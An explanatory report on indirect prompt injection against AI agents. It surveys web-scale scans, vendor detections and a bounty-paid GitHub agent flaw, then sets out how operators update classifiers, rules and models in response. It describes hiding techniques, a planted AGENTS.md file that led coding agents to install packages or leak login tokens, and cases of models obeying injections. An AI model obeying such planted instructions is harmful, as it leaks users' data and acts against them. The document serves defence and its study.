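### Google's scan of the public web

*AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, describes how Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Software first looked for phrases common in injections. Google then used Gemini to assess the intent of each passage and whether it fitted the rest of the document, and people reviewed the results.

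The second and third steps were necessary because most of the raw matches were harmless quotations of attacks in research papers, blog posts and security articles. These kinds of text also cause false alarms in trained classifiers.

Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling assistants to change their tone. Some website owners asked assistants to add useful context to summaries, which Google considers benign. Businesses told assistants to recommend them over their competitors, and one of these prompts seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Other website owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to send them to a page of text that never finishes loading.

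Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and they were crude. It also found commands to delete every file on the user's machine, but thought they were unlikely to work. Most seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. Google saw little use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several monthly archives and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google took this as a sign of growing interest in injection, but it gave no counts. If the cases were independent, chance could easily explain a rise from 25 to 33 but not one from 2,500 to 3,300, though both are increases of 32%. The cases probably aren't independent, because one website owner can add the same hidden text to a thousand pages. The archives also vary in size, and Google didn't say whether it had adjusted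 for that.

### Unit 42's detections

Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells protection against these attacks. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) analyses injections found in data from the company's security products and identifies 22 techniques for hiding and wording them. Some attackers shrink text to zero size or move it off the screen. Others use a script to assemble the instruction after the page has loaded, so a scanner that reads only the original source code misses it. Attackers also get past phrase filters by putting invisible characters between letters, swapping in lookalike letters from other alphabets or splitting a command across several parts of the page.

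The most common categories were:

| | Most common | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's intent | Irrelevant output, 28.6% | Destroying data, 14.2% | Getting past AI content moderation, 9.5% |
| Delivery | Visible text, 37.8% | Text in the attributes of HTML tags, 19.8% | Text hidden by the page's styling, 16.9% |
| Persuasion | Social engineering, 85.2% | Code-like syntax, 7.0% | Several languages, 2.1% |

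Social engineering here means presenting the instruction as legitimate, for instance as a security update or an order from an administrator. The figure for HTML attributes is 19.8% in Unit 42's text but 18.6% in its chart. The chart's other parts total 80.2%, so 19.8% is probably correct. The error is minor, but Unit 42 published no totals, so readers can't check any of the percentages or tell how many pages they represent.

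The most elaborate case, which Unit 42 reported in December 2025, was a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it. The attacker had labelled the methods and apparently hoped at least one would get past the filters. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attack of its kind on the live web, but it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer.

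Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted. A hidden comment telling agents to delete their database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent would obey it. A company that sells protection has an incentive to make threats look serious, so Unit 42's finding that the most common aim was merely to produce irrelevant output is more credible.

### A count across 1.2 billion web addresses

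*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides the counts that the company studies lack. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, which covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They collected phrases from known attacks and swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 search phrases. Two reviewers then grouped similar matches and inspected examples to decide whether each text contained instructions for a model or only discussed them.

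The search produced 27,860 candidates on 20,350 pages. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

About 43% of the candidates were therefore real, which seems to conflict with Google's finding that most matches were harmless. Much of the difference comes from HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before a page. The researchers counted all 5,408 matches in headers as real without reviewing them, because standard headers are very unlikely to contain such phrases. Only about 30% of the other candidates were real, which is consistent with Google's experience. Injections in headers also pose less risk than their number suggests, because an agent that receives only the text of a page never reads them.

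The pages were on just 285 hosts. One instruction for assistants to send the user to a particular website appeared 1,262 times on a single host. The number of people planting injections is probably much closer to the number of hosts than to the number of pages, although a site such as a job board can host text from many unrelated people.

To study the injections' objectives, the researchers added examples from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the collection to 15,387 injections. Some had more than one objective, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

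| Objective | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or degrade its output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 27% |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a business or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Most of the disruptive injections asked for nonsense, such as a list of random numbers, and 157 contained commands for actions such as deleting a database. Many of the others came from website owners defending their content against data collection. For example, 598 injections on 41 pages were decoys that tried to make an agent contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself.

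Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections they found contained an instruction for the model to abandon its task, and they advise defenders to look for this pattern first. But many of their search phrases were commands of this type, so the search was bound to find mostly such injections. They acknowledge that they may have missed disguised, implicit and non-English attacks, and describe their count as a lower bound.

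To test whether the injections worked, the researchers also took 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. They obeyed most often when given plain text, at a rate of 3.9% overall and 8% for small models. The rate was 1.1% when models received the page's HTML, which often contains clues that the injected text was hidden. However, about a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mainly because the page was too long for the model, so the lower rate partly reflects failures rather than resistance. In six runs, the model recognised the injection and obeyed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't measure how often an injection would make an agent send a file or make a payment.

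The evidence on how long injections last is mixed. The researchers checked archived copies from a year earlier, found that 66% of the available pages already contained an injection, and concluded that many injections are long-lived. But every page in this comparison still had one in October 2025, so it leaves out injections that disappeared before then. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, they couldn't find 34% of the injections that had been in ordinary page elements. Some of the missing injections had been in job advertisements or other listings that had since expired.

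### Forcepoint's ten sites

Forcepoint, another security vendor, published its findings in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live websites that the company found by searching for four common phrases. One contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained text meant to direct them to a donation link. Others had instructions to provide a secret key, visit an administrator's page or delete what appeared to be a backup folder. The text was often in code comments, page metadata or nearly invisible type.

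Sewani calls these attacks "actively weaponized" and takes the similar wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Several of the examples look more like jokes. One asks for a poem about corn, another asks for the word "cows" to be repeated, and a developer's note labels a third "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label is a disguise, but a joke is the simpler explanation. The request for a secret key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a common name for the hidden answer in a hacking exercise.

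People can also copy prompts from one another without coordinating. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their collection but saw no evidence of coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared Google's and Forcepoint's reports and noted that neither company had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

### What the studies add up to

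The studies disagree about what a typical injection looks like. Visible text accounted for 37.8% of Unit 42's cases, but only about 5% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were visible in ordinary page elements. Data destruction made up 14.2% of Unit 42's cases, while destructive commands appeared in about 1% of the larger Khodayari collection. The teams searched different data and used different categories, so an operator can't assume that a detector for hidden text will catch nearly everything, or that one in seven attackers wants to destroy data.

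Google and the academic researchers both found that nonsense, pranks and self-promotion are much more common than theft. Both used Common Crawl, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources.

All of these figures count attempts, and none of the four reports identifies a victim. An injected page does no harm unless an agent opens it. Agents don't choose pages at random, so the figure of 8 pages per million isn't their chance of encountering an injection. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular websites and higher rates on obscure ones. Job listings and shopping sites had unusually high rates even among some of the more popular sites, so an assistant that screens job applicants may encounter injections much more often than the average suggests.

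None of the web scans cover private email. Common Crawl also skips pages behind logins and most social media, which Google has left for a separate study. A malicious website could avoid the scans by showing its injection only to visitors it recognises as AI agents. Attackers who want to steal something have good reason to use these less visible routes. The crude attacks found on public pages are therefore weak evidence about the attacks that reach a company's mailboxes.

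### Newer reports from 2026

Reports from the second half of the year describe more obviously criminal attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security vendor Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. Such tools would let less skilled people attempt these attacks.

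Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an attack that a scan of web pages would probably miss. Forever Security found a file called AGENTS.md on a customer's computer. Developers use files with this name to give instructions to coding agents, and a website can save one to the Downloads folder without asking the user. This file, aimed at OpenAI's Codex, looked like long, dull engineering guidelines but contained an instruction to install a malicious package.

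Forever's software stopped the attack. In the company's tests, Codex followed the instructions in the file in more than 90% of attempts when it trusted the Downloads folder because the user had worked there before. Nearly all these tests used a harmless substitute for the package. The researchers then wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code. In about half of their tests, this file sent the agent's requests, with the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled.

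These rates are far higher than the 1.6% for injections from the web, mainly because the files targeted particular products and imitated instructions that coding agents are supposed to follow. The researchers created the Claude Code attack themselves, so only the Codex attack was found on the customer's computer. Nobody knew how the file had got there. One case can't show how common such files are, and Forever, like Unit 42, sells protection against such attacks.

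Attackers can also put malicious instructions in the tools that agents use, which is called tool poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) covers an analysis by Ox Security, another vendor, of 542,207 open-source components. Injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious and 26% of the flagged skills, which are packages that teach an agent to do a particular job. Ox also found that 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where outsiders can't verify the code.

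### What a usable report contains

Unit 42 summarises each case by website, intent, delivery, wording and severity. This is a good start, but an operator also needs to know which systems are vulnerable and how often the attack works. A useful report on the sixth invoice might contain:

- **Effect:** the assistant searches for tax documents and emails them to an outside address.
- **Route:** an email from an unknown sender, with the instruction in text too small for a person to see.
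- **Conditions:** the product, model version, available tools and approval settings.
- **Success rate:** of 55 assistants that opened the message, 3 sent documents. In replays, one assistant sent them in 14 of 20 runs.
- **Dates:** when the attack first appeared and when someone last confirmed that it worked.
- **Indicators:** the sender, the outside address and a code computed from the hidden text.
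- **Defences:** which ones the attack got past and which one stopped it.

The success rate should come with its denominator. "Three assistants were fooled" could describe a very dangerous attack or one that nearly always fails.

People who report an attack also have to avoid spreading it. Security companies commonly put brackets around the dots in a malicious web address so that nobody clicks on it by accident. Unit 42 also shows attack text in screenshots and begins its article with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands on the page. That notice is an instruction to AI agents, so a detector could mistake it for an injection. Screenshots are safer than plain text but make it harder for developers to test their own systems. A company could publish a description of the attack and give the exact text only to defenders who need it.

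### Exact phrases and general techniques

Threat reports contain both indicators and techniques. An indicator is a specific trace of an attack, such as a web address or an exact phrase. A technique is a general way of attacking, such as hiding instructions in invisible text.

Indicators quickly become outdated because an attacker can open a new email account or reword an instruction in minutes. Switching to a new technique takes more work, because the attacker has to find another way to get text past the user and into the model.

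Even so, some phrases stay in use for a long time, because many people who put injections on web pages copy a familiar template and leave it there for months. A list of common phrases will catch much of this text. It can also match security writing that quotes attacks, so Sewani suggests checking whether the matched text is hidden and whether it gives an order.

Detecting a technique can also flag legitimate content. Websites hide text for many legitimate reasons, such as providing labels for blind users or menus that open only on request, and a rule that blocked all hidden text would remove these too.

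Indicators also tend to lose their context as they pass from one service to another. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an entry in an online threat database, comes from Forcepoint's report through a summary by AlienVault, a threat-sharing service. It lists five of the ten websites but doesn't describe what each one did. One is the blog with the word "cows", whose hidden text also includes a request for assistants to credit the author. An operator that imported the list might block the blog as if it were as dangerous as the site with the request for $5,000. Staff who found the same address in all three places might also think three organisations had confirmed the threat, when all the evidence came from Forcepoint.

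### Catalogues and sharing groups

Companies often use different names for the same attack. Unit 42 calls text inside an HTML tag "attribute cloaking", for example, while another company might call it "hidden markup". Public catalogues give common attacks a standard name.

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It groups techniques by tactic, the attacker's goal at a particular stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Prompt injection has its own entry, with separate subtypes for direct and indirect attacks. ATLAS also includes case studies that describe attacks as sequences of techniques. An analyst could describe the invoice attack as an indirect injection followed by data collection and theft, then look for other cases with the same sequence.

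OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language model applications. The list is for developers and covers weaknesses in their products, whereas ATLAS describes what attackers do. OWASP's advice includes treating outside content as untrusted and filtering for known patterns. Khodayari and colleagues cited this advice in support of their phrase search.

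These catalogues are too general to replace a detailed report. For example, white text in an invoice and a false AGENTS.md file are both indirect injections, but they need different detectors. Catalogue entries also don't show how often attackers use a technique.

Sharing groups pass on more specific information, often before it becomes public. Unit 42 shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that use each other's intelligence to protect their own customers. Banking, healthcare and other industries have similar groups. Members often label information with the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how widely recipients may share it. AlienVault marked its Forcepoint summary "white", so anyone could share it. A company that reported the sixth invoice would probably choose a stricter label until it had warned the affected users.

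### Flaws that earned a bounty but no public advisory

In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he named "Comment and Control", which he had developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. These agents run in GitHub Actions, which automates jobs for software projects. An attacker could put instructions in a comment or the title of a proposed change, and the agent could then leak access keys.

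Claw Times, citing the news site The Register, reports that all three vendors paid the researchers a bounty, but none published a security advisory or issued a CVE, a numbered public record of a software flaw. The claim therefore rests on The Register's report alone. If it is correct, the bounties show that the vendors took the flaws seriously. The lack of advisories does not show that the vendors left them unrepaired, because a vendor can fix a product without announcing it.

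A vendor might not issue a CVE for a prompt injection flaw. CVEs work best when a flaw affects particular versions of a program and an update removes it, but changing a model may only make an attack less likely to succeed. Customers may also have nothing to install when a vendor repairs a service on its own servers. Neither reason rules out a CVE, since Microsoft issued one for EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw that it repaired on its own servers.

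The case for an advisory is stronger here because the agents worked inside customers' software projects and had access to their keys. Customers needed to know which settings were unsafe, when the danger began and whether to replace their keys. Guan's post made the attack public, but a company that checks only for new CVEs could easily have missed it. It would also need to follow security researchers' publications and ask vendors whether a reported attack affects the version it uses.

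## Turning a threat report into an updated defence

An operator that learns of a new attack must test whether it works on its own system, decide which defence to change, and make sure the change doesn't block legitimate work. Google and OpenAI have published the most detailed accounts of how they do this. Google's process starts from a catalogue of attacks collected from many sources, while OpenAI's relies heavily on a model that generates new ones.

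### How Google updates Workspace

Workspace is Google's set of office products, including Gmail and Docs, in which its Gemini assistant works. Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated attack software, outside researchers and public reports. Gavish describes the steps that follow:

1. Staff reproduce the attack, check whether the catalogue already contains it, classify it by technique and effect, and assign it to the people responsible.
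2. A tool called Simula generates synthetic variants of the attack.
3. Staff split the variants into a training set and a validation set, which they keep back for testing.
4. They update one or more of four kinds of defence.
5. They simulate attacks on Workspace products with and without the change, using the same test files each time.

Configuration rules are the quickest defence to change. They can require the user's confirmation, sanitise URLs or restrict which tools the assistant may use one after another. Google keeps these settings in a central policy engine, so staff can change them without retraining a model. Staff can also block a reported phrase with a regular expression while they work on a broader fix.

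The other three defences use the synthetic variants. Google retrains its classifiers on them. Staff rewrite the instructions given to language-model judges and measure whether the new version does better. Google also trains Gemini to ignore commands inside a document while still doing what the user asked. For the invoice assistant, a rule might stop the tax documents from leaving, a classifier might remove the sixth invoice, and a better-trained model might only summarise it.

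Running the same simulation with and without a change is a sound way to measure its effect, but Google uses the new synthetic data both to train its defences and to test them. If Simula never produces a certain kind of variant, such as an instruction split between two emails, the classifier won't learn to detect it and the test won't reveal the gap.

Gavish gives only one figure, a 75% increase in synthetic data generation from the new workflow, and doesn't give the baseline. He also reports that training Gemini reduced the attack success rate without harming its routine work, but doesn't say how much the rate fell. Google hasn't published how long an update takes or how many false alarms it adds.

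### How OpenAI updates Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI described how it had built an automated attacker for its Atlas browser agent. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. It works like this:

1. The attacker writes an injection meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer.
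2. A simulator predicts how the agent would behave if it came across the injection, and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the trace to revise the injection, and repeats the simulation several times before settling on a final version.
4. Training uses the success or failure of its attacks to improve the attacker.

The trace is much more useful than a pass or fail result. If it shows that the agent nearly sent an email but stopped because the recipient was unfamiliar, the attacker can revise the injection to address that. Outside attackers can't do this as easily, because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

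Reinforcement learning suits attacks that take many steps and whose success is clear only at the end. OpenAI says its attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker emails the user an instruction for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, sends the resignation and never writes the reply. TechInformed reports that the updated defences flagged the attempt. This shows that OpenAI could update its defences against an attack it already knew about, but one demonstration is weak evidence of how well they would handle new ones.

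OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on successful attacks, focusing on those the current version fails to resist. It has already released one such version to all Atlas users. The traces also reveal weaknesses outside the model, including in monitoring and in the agent's safety instructions. For example, after seeing a trace of the resignation attack, staff might add a check for emails sent when the user asked only for a draft.

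OpenAI says it can also feed techniques seen in real attacks into this process, imitate them and change its defences in response, but it doesn't describe a case where it did so. It claims to be finding new strategies before they appear in real attacks. That is plausible but hard to check, because no company can count the attacks it failed to notice.

Like Google, OpenAI doesn't report attack success rates from before and after the update, the time from discovery to release, or whether the new agent got worse at ordinary work. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported in June that the security company LayerX had bypassed guardrails in several AI browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas. The December update was a response to different attacks, so this doesn't show that it failed.

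### Anthropic's before-and-after figures

In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 8.0% of cases with no added safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Because the model stayed the same, the drop from 7.6% to 1.4% shows how much the improved safeguards helped.

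*Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes how Anthropic has continued to update these defences. The company adds attacks that succeed against a current model to a library, which it uses to train later models and safeguards. The attacks come from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When its newer models resisted every attack in an older test, Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional testers.

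On the stronger test, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 17.6% of cases without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards available in November 2025. Those safeguards stopped only about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with more than 80% in the original test. The two tests used different attackers, grading and model settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the gap strongly supports the argument in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) that detectors need regular retraining to keep up with new attacks.

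Claude Opus 5 did better on the stronger test. Its attack success rate was 3.8% without safeguards and 0% with updated probes and a classifier that checks actions. Anthropic's posts don't include false positive rates for these safeguards or the time it took to update them.

### Learning from a few examples

A newly reported attack may come with only one or two examples, too few to train a classifier in the usual way. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem for jailbreaks. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model summarised each strategy and made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write similar attacks with different harmful goals. The researchers then used these attacks to update a classifier that screened users' requests.

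The retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new examples of the same strategies and by 93.6% on modified strategies, such as a request in Morse code instead of a simple letter cipher. Regular expressions written by a language model also worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the modified ones.

Training the classifier on synthetic attacks instead of repeated copies of the original ones cut the average attack success rate across both tests from 12% to about 1.3%. Generating more synthetic attacks helped more than using a more capable model to write them.

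Peng and colleagues assumed that someone would notice a successful jailbreak soon afterwards. They also acknowledged that rapid response works best when each failure does little harm. This is a serious limitation for agents, which can do lasting harm in a single session.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in a real product. The security company Sangfor uses it to update a small classifier that screens for jailbreaks and harmful content. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Models then write about 4,000 training examples in five hours and check them in three, and retraining takes another six. The total is about 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs extra training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did most of the work.

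About half of the synthetic examples are harmless. For a new category such as help with gambling, the harmless examples also discuss gambling, so the classifier can't learn to block everything on the subject. Sangfor then keeps all the examples that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some that it handles well. In the gambling test, training only on the difficult examples gave a false positive rate of 8.8%, compared with 1.5% when training on the mixture.

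Sangfor releases a new version only if its F1 is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new training data. A version that falls between these results gets extra training. After two failures, people take over. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training data.

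These times are only a rough guide for prompt injection, because Sangfor's classifier handles single requests and short exchanges, not long web pages. The release rule would also need to be stricter for an email assistant, because so few of its sessions contain attacks.

Some defences can adapt without retraining. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that stores each new attack in a memory, which a language model consults before deciding whether to block a request. Each entry gives the conditions for blocking a request and describes similar requests that are safe. In tests of harmful requests to agents, the guard refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, compared with 28% to 53% for other guards with a memory. Describing the safe cases clearly helps, but few people would use an assistant that refused even 7% of their work. The tests covered jailbreaks, not prompt injections.

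### Synthetic injections and their harmless twins

*Fence* (2026) applies similar methods to prompt injection, training a small classifier on 500 harmless queries from an application's logs and 500 synthetic attacks. The classifier had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless queries) of 0.92 on a test of 467 harmless queries and 114 attacks, none of them synthetic. An otherwise similar classifier scored 0.86 when a model wrote its training attacks from a simple prompt. The method for generating attacks therefore matters, though the test was small and covered only user queries, not documents or web pages.

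Synthetic injections should vary in both content and position. The method in *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) varies the malicious instructions and inserts them in different parts of the model's input. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a system that uses 74 open models to write attacks and pairs each attack with a similar harmless case. Using many models makes the classifier less likely to learn one model's writing style.

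*BrowseSafe++* shows how to build training data from attacks in live traffic. Its researchers, most of whom worked at the browser company Perplexity, started with about 1.15 million pages that a deployed agent had read. An existing classifier had flagged some of these, and others matched one of 25 patterns. After removing duplicates, the researchers asked three language models to judge each page twice, and kept the page if at least four of the six answers identified an injection. Only 5.3% of pages passed. A model then replaced private details on each page but left the injection unchanged, and software made a copy of the page without the injection. After further checks, 32,187 pairs from live traffic remained.

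The detector trained on these pairs has to classify each page correctly and also give the attacked page a higher score than its clean twin. During training, the researchers minimised

loss = classification error + λ · log(1 + e^(*m* − *f*(attacked) + *f*(clean)))

where *f* is the detector's score, *m* is the desired gap between the two scores and λ sets how much that gap matters. Since the pages differ only in the injection, the detector gains nothing from learning that attacks tend to appear on, say, shopping sites.

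The text detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML and 7.4% in Markdown, while GPT-5.5 flagged about 21% in both formats. Because of how the researchers collected the pages, the training data could not include attacks that both the original classifier and the patterns missed. An operator that learns only from its own alerts also can't learn from the attacks it misses.

### Choosing which defence to change

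The table compares the main kinds of update. Durations are scarce because Google and OpenAI don't publish them.

| Update | Speed | Breadth | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration rule | Faster than retraining, according to Gavish | A phrase, an address or a sequence of tool calls | Blocks legitimate work that matches the rule |
| New instructions for a judge | No published duration from Google | Attacks that fit the description, even if reworded | Can change verdicts on unrelated cases |
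| Retrained classifier | 16 to 24 hours per threat for Ming and colleagues, on jailbreaks and harmful content | Variants that resemble the training examples | New false alarms; may miss attacks it used to catch |
| Retrained agent | No published duration from Google or OpenAI | Potentially many attacks, including some that detectors miss | May change how the agent does ordinary tasks |

VentureBeat reports that OpenAI can patch vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent within hours. The article doesn't specify the kind of update, and a new rule is much easier to deliver in hours than a new model.

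Rules that block a harmful result can be broader than the table suggests. Microsoft (2025) lists blocking known ways to steal data among its defences. For example, if a rule stops the assistant from loading images from unknown addresses, an attacker can't use those images to steal data, however the injection is worded.

### Following one report through the loop

Suppose the email assistant's operator reads a threat report saying that attackers are hiding instructions in HTML attributes. An attribute is extra information inside an HTML tag, such as the alt text that describes an image to blind users or the title that appears when the pointer is over a link. *Hidden prompts in HTML* lists both as places where attackers can hide instructions. Many emails are written in HTML, so the threat report could apply to emailed invoices as well as web pages.

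**Does the assistant read attributes?** Staff put a different nonsense word in each HTML attribute of a test email, ask the assistant to open the email, and then search the trace for those words. For example, if the software converts emails to Markdown, the words from the alt text and link titles might reach the model while the others don't. Staff should repeat the test for attachments and web pages, which may go through different software. If none of the words reach the model, the reported attack can't work, and the operator only needs to repeat the test when it changes the conversion software.

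Staff also have to check what the detectors receive. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports on a defence that examined only the user's query, although the attack came in a retrieved document. The defence changed nothing in any of the attack sessions, and the attack success rate was 88.9%, compared with 88.6% without a defence. The email operator would have the same problem if its classifier checked only the visible text of an invoice.

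**Reproducing the attack.** Staff put the reported text into the alt text of a logo and run the assistant in an isolated mailbox. Suppose the assistant forwards a fake tax document in 6 of 40 runs, and in none of 40 runs with a clean logo. The attack works, and staff can compare later results with this rate. If the attack fails in every run, staff should still try a few rewordings before closing the case, because the original may have been written for another model.

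**Adding a temporary rule.** Some invoices show the total as an image and give the amount as text only in the alt text, so removing all alt text would lose useful information. A narrower rule could remove alt text and link titles longer than 200 characters from unknown senders' emails. Before switching it on, staff test it on the previous day's mail without changing any emails. Suppose it matches 3,000 emails, and four in a sample of 100 of them would have lost useful information. The rule would then remove useful information from about 120 genuine emails a day, which may be acceptable for two weeks if the assistant tells users when it has left something out. The rule should have a named owner and an expiry date.

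Staff also search old traces, because the attack may have reached users before anyone reported it. As in the investigation of the sixth invoice, they search for the behaviour as well as the exact phrase, looking for sessions in which the assistant read long alt text and then sent something to a new address. Suppose they find 60 such sessions from the past three months. In two of them, the assistant sent files to a stranger, and the earlier theft happened five weeks before the report came out. The operator now has an incident to investigate as well as a defence to update. The other 58 sessions are harmless, and they make good training examples because a crude detector would flag them.

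The search works only if the operator kept full traces of every session. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI required monitoring of all ChatGPT agent activity after finding that checks on only a sample had missed critical attacks. Here too, keeping one session in ten would leave only a 19% chance of having at least one of the two thefts on record.

**Generating variants.** A model rewrites the attack in several languages, with different goals, lengths and excuses, and places it in both alt text and link titles. Each variant has a harmless counterpart with an ordinary description of about the same length in the same place. Otherwise, the classifier may learn that long alt text is always an attack. Staff convert every variant to Markdown and discard any that lose their instruction in the conversion.

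Developers also test the classifier on some whole groups of attacks that they keep out of training, such as every attack in a link title and every attack in Spanish. If they held back a random tenth of the attacks instead, nearly identical attacks would appear in both training and testing, and the classifier would score well by memorising them.

**Retraining and checking for false alarms.** The operator trains a new classifier on the old and new examples together, then tests it on the held-back groups and on attacks from earlier reports. It also runs the new version in shadow deployment alongside the old one. Suppose the old version flags 100 sessions in a day, the new one flags 160, and both flag the same 80. Analysts need to read only the 100 sessions that just one version flagged. The 80 that only the new version flagged show what the update has added, and may be mostly false alarms. The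 20 that only the old version flagged are just as important, because some may be attacks the new version now misses.

### Releasing the update and retiring the rule

The operator could let the new classifier act on 1% of sessions for a day, then on 10%, then on all of them. With a million sessions a day, 1% is 10,000. If the new version wrongly flags 1% of those, staff will see about 100 false alarms and can stop the release. But if its false positive rate has risen from 1 to 5 in 100,000, they will see only about one false alarm every two days. The comparison on full live traffic is better for finding such small changes. The staged release helps staff find problems that appear only when the classifier acts, such as delays or an assistant that keeps trying to reopen a message that software has removed.

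A slow release leaves most users without the new classifier at first, so the temporary rule should stay on for everyone until the release is complete. Staff should keep the old classifier available and decide in advance what would make them go back to it, such as a doubling of the share of emails removed. The rule and the new classifier need separate switches, because the operator may have to withdraw one while keeping the other.

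Microsoft is releasing prompt injection detection for email in Defender for Office 365 in stages. A public preview was due to start in early July, and Microsoft moved the general release from early September to early October (Microsoft, 2026). The software automatically quarantines an email only if it identifies an injection with high confidence, and does so before an AI system can process the email. The feature is on by default, so eligible customers get the protection without doing anything, but they need to know where to look for a missing email. This schedule is for launching a new feature, and an operator responding to an active attack couldn't wait three months between preview and general release.

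Once the new classifier protects everyone, staff can set the temporary rule to record matches without removing anything. If the classifier catches every attack the rule would have caught over the next two weeks, they can delete the rule. Leaving it active would keep damaging about 120 genuine emails a day, and a system with hundreds of forgotten rules becomes very hard to repair. The attack itself should stay in the permanent test set.

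Staff may also find a better repair. If the assistant doesn't need link titles, the conversion software can drop all of them. Attackers then can't hide instructions there, and the software doesn't have to recognise an attack.

### How an update can go wrong

A defence may learn the wording of a reported attack instead of the technique. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that a set of open-source detectors caught about 92% of attacks containing an explicit command to override instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections without one. Attackers can exploit this by rewording an attack until it works. In *BrowseSafe++*, injections that succeeded on a few percent of tasks reached success rates of up to 95% after software revised them using the agent's responses. Testing a classifier on groups of attacks it hasn't trained on helps reveal a reliance on wording before release.

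Training a classifier on new attacks can also make it forget old ones, because the training changes the internal values it used to recognise them. Ming and colleagues avoid this by training each version from the original base model on the examples kept from every previous update. Their classifier's F1 on the first new threat, jailbreaks in classical Chinese, was 96.7 when they added it and 96.2 after five more updates. Starting from the base model each time also means that later versions inherit nothing from a bad version that the operator has withdrawn. Judges can have a similar problem, since a long new instruction about, say, HTML attributes may make the model pay less attention to other attacks.

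Bad rules can interrupt legitimate work. Suppose the operator blocks emails that ask the reader to ignore the previous message, because a reported attack used those words. Suppliers often use similar words when they send a corrected invoice. The rule would remove the correction and leave the original, so the user might pay the wrong amount without anyone seeing an error. To find such problems, staff need to count the messages each rule removes and regularly read a sample of them. Users also need a way to recover removed messages.

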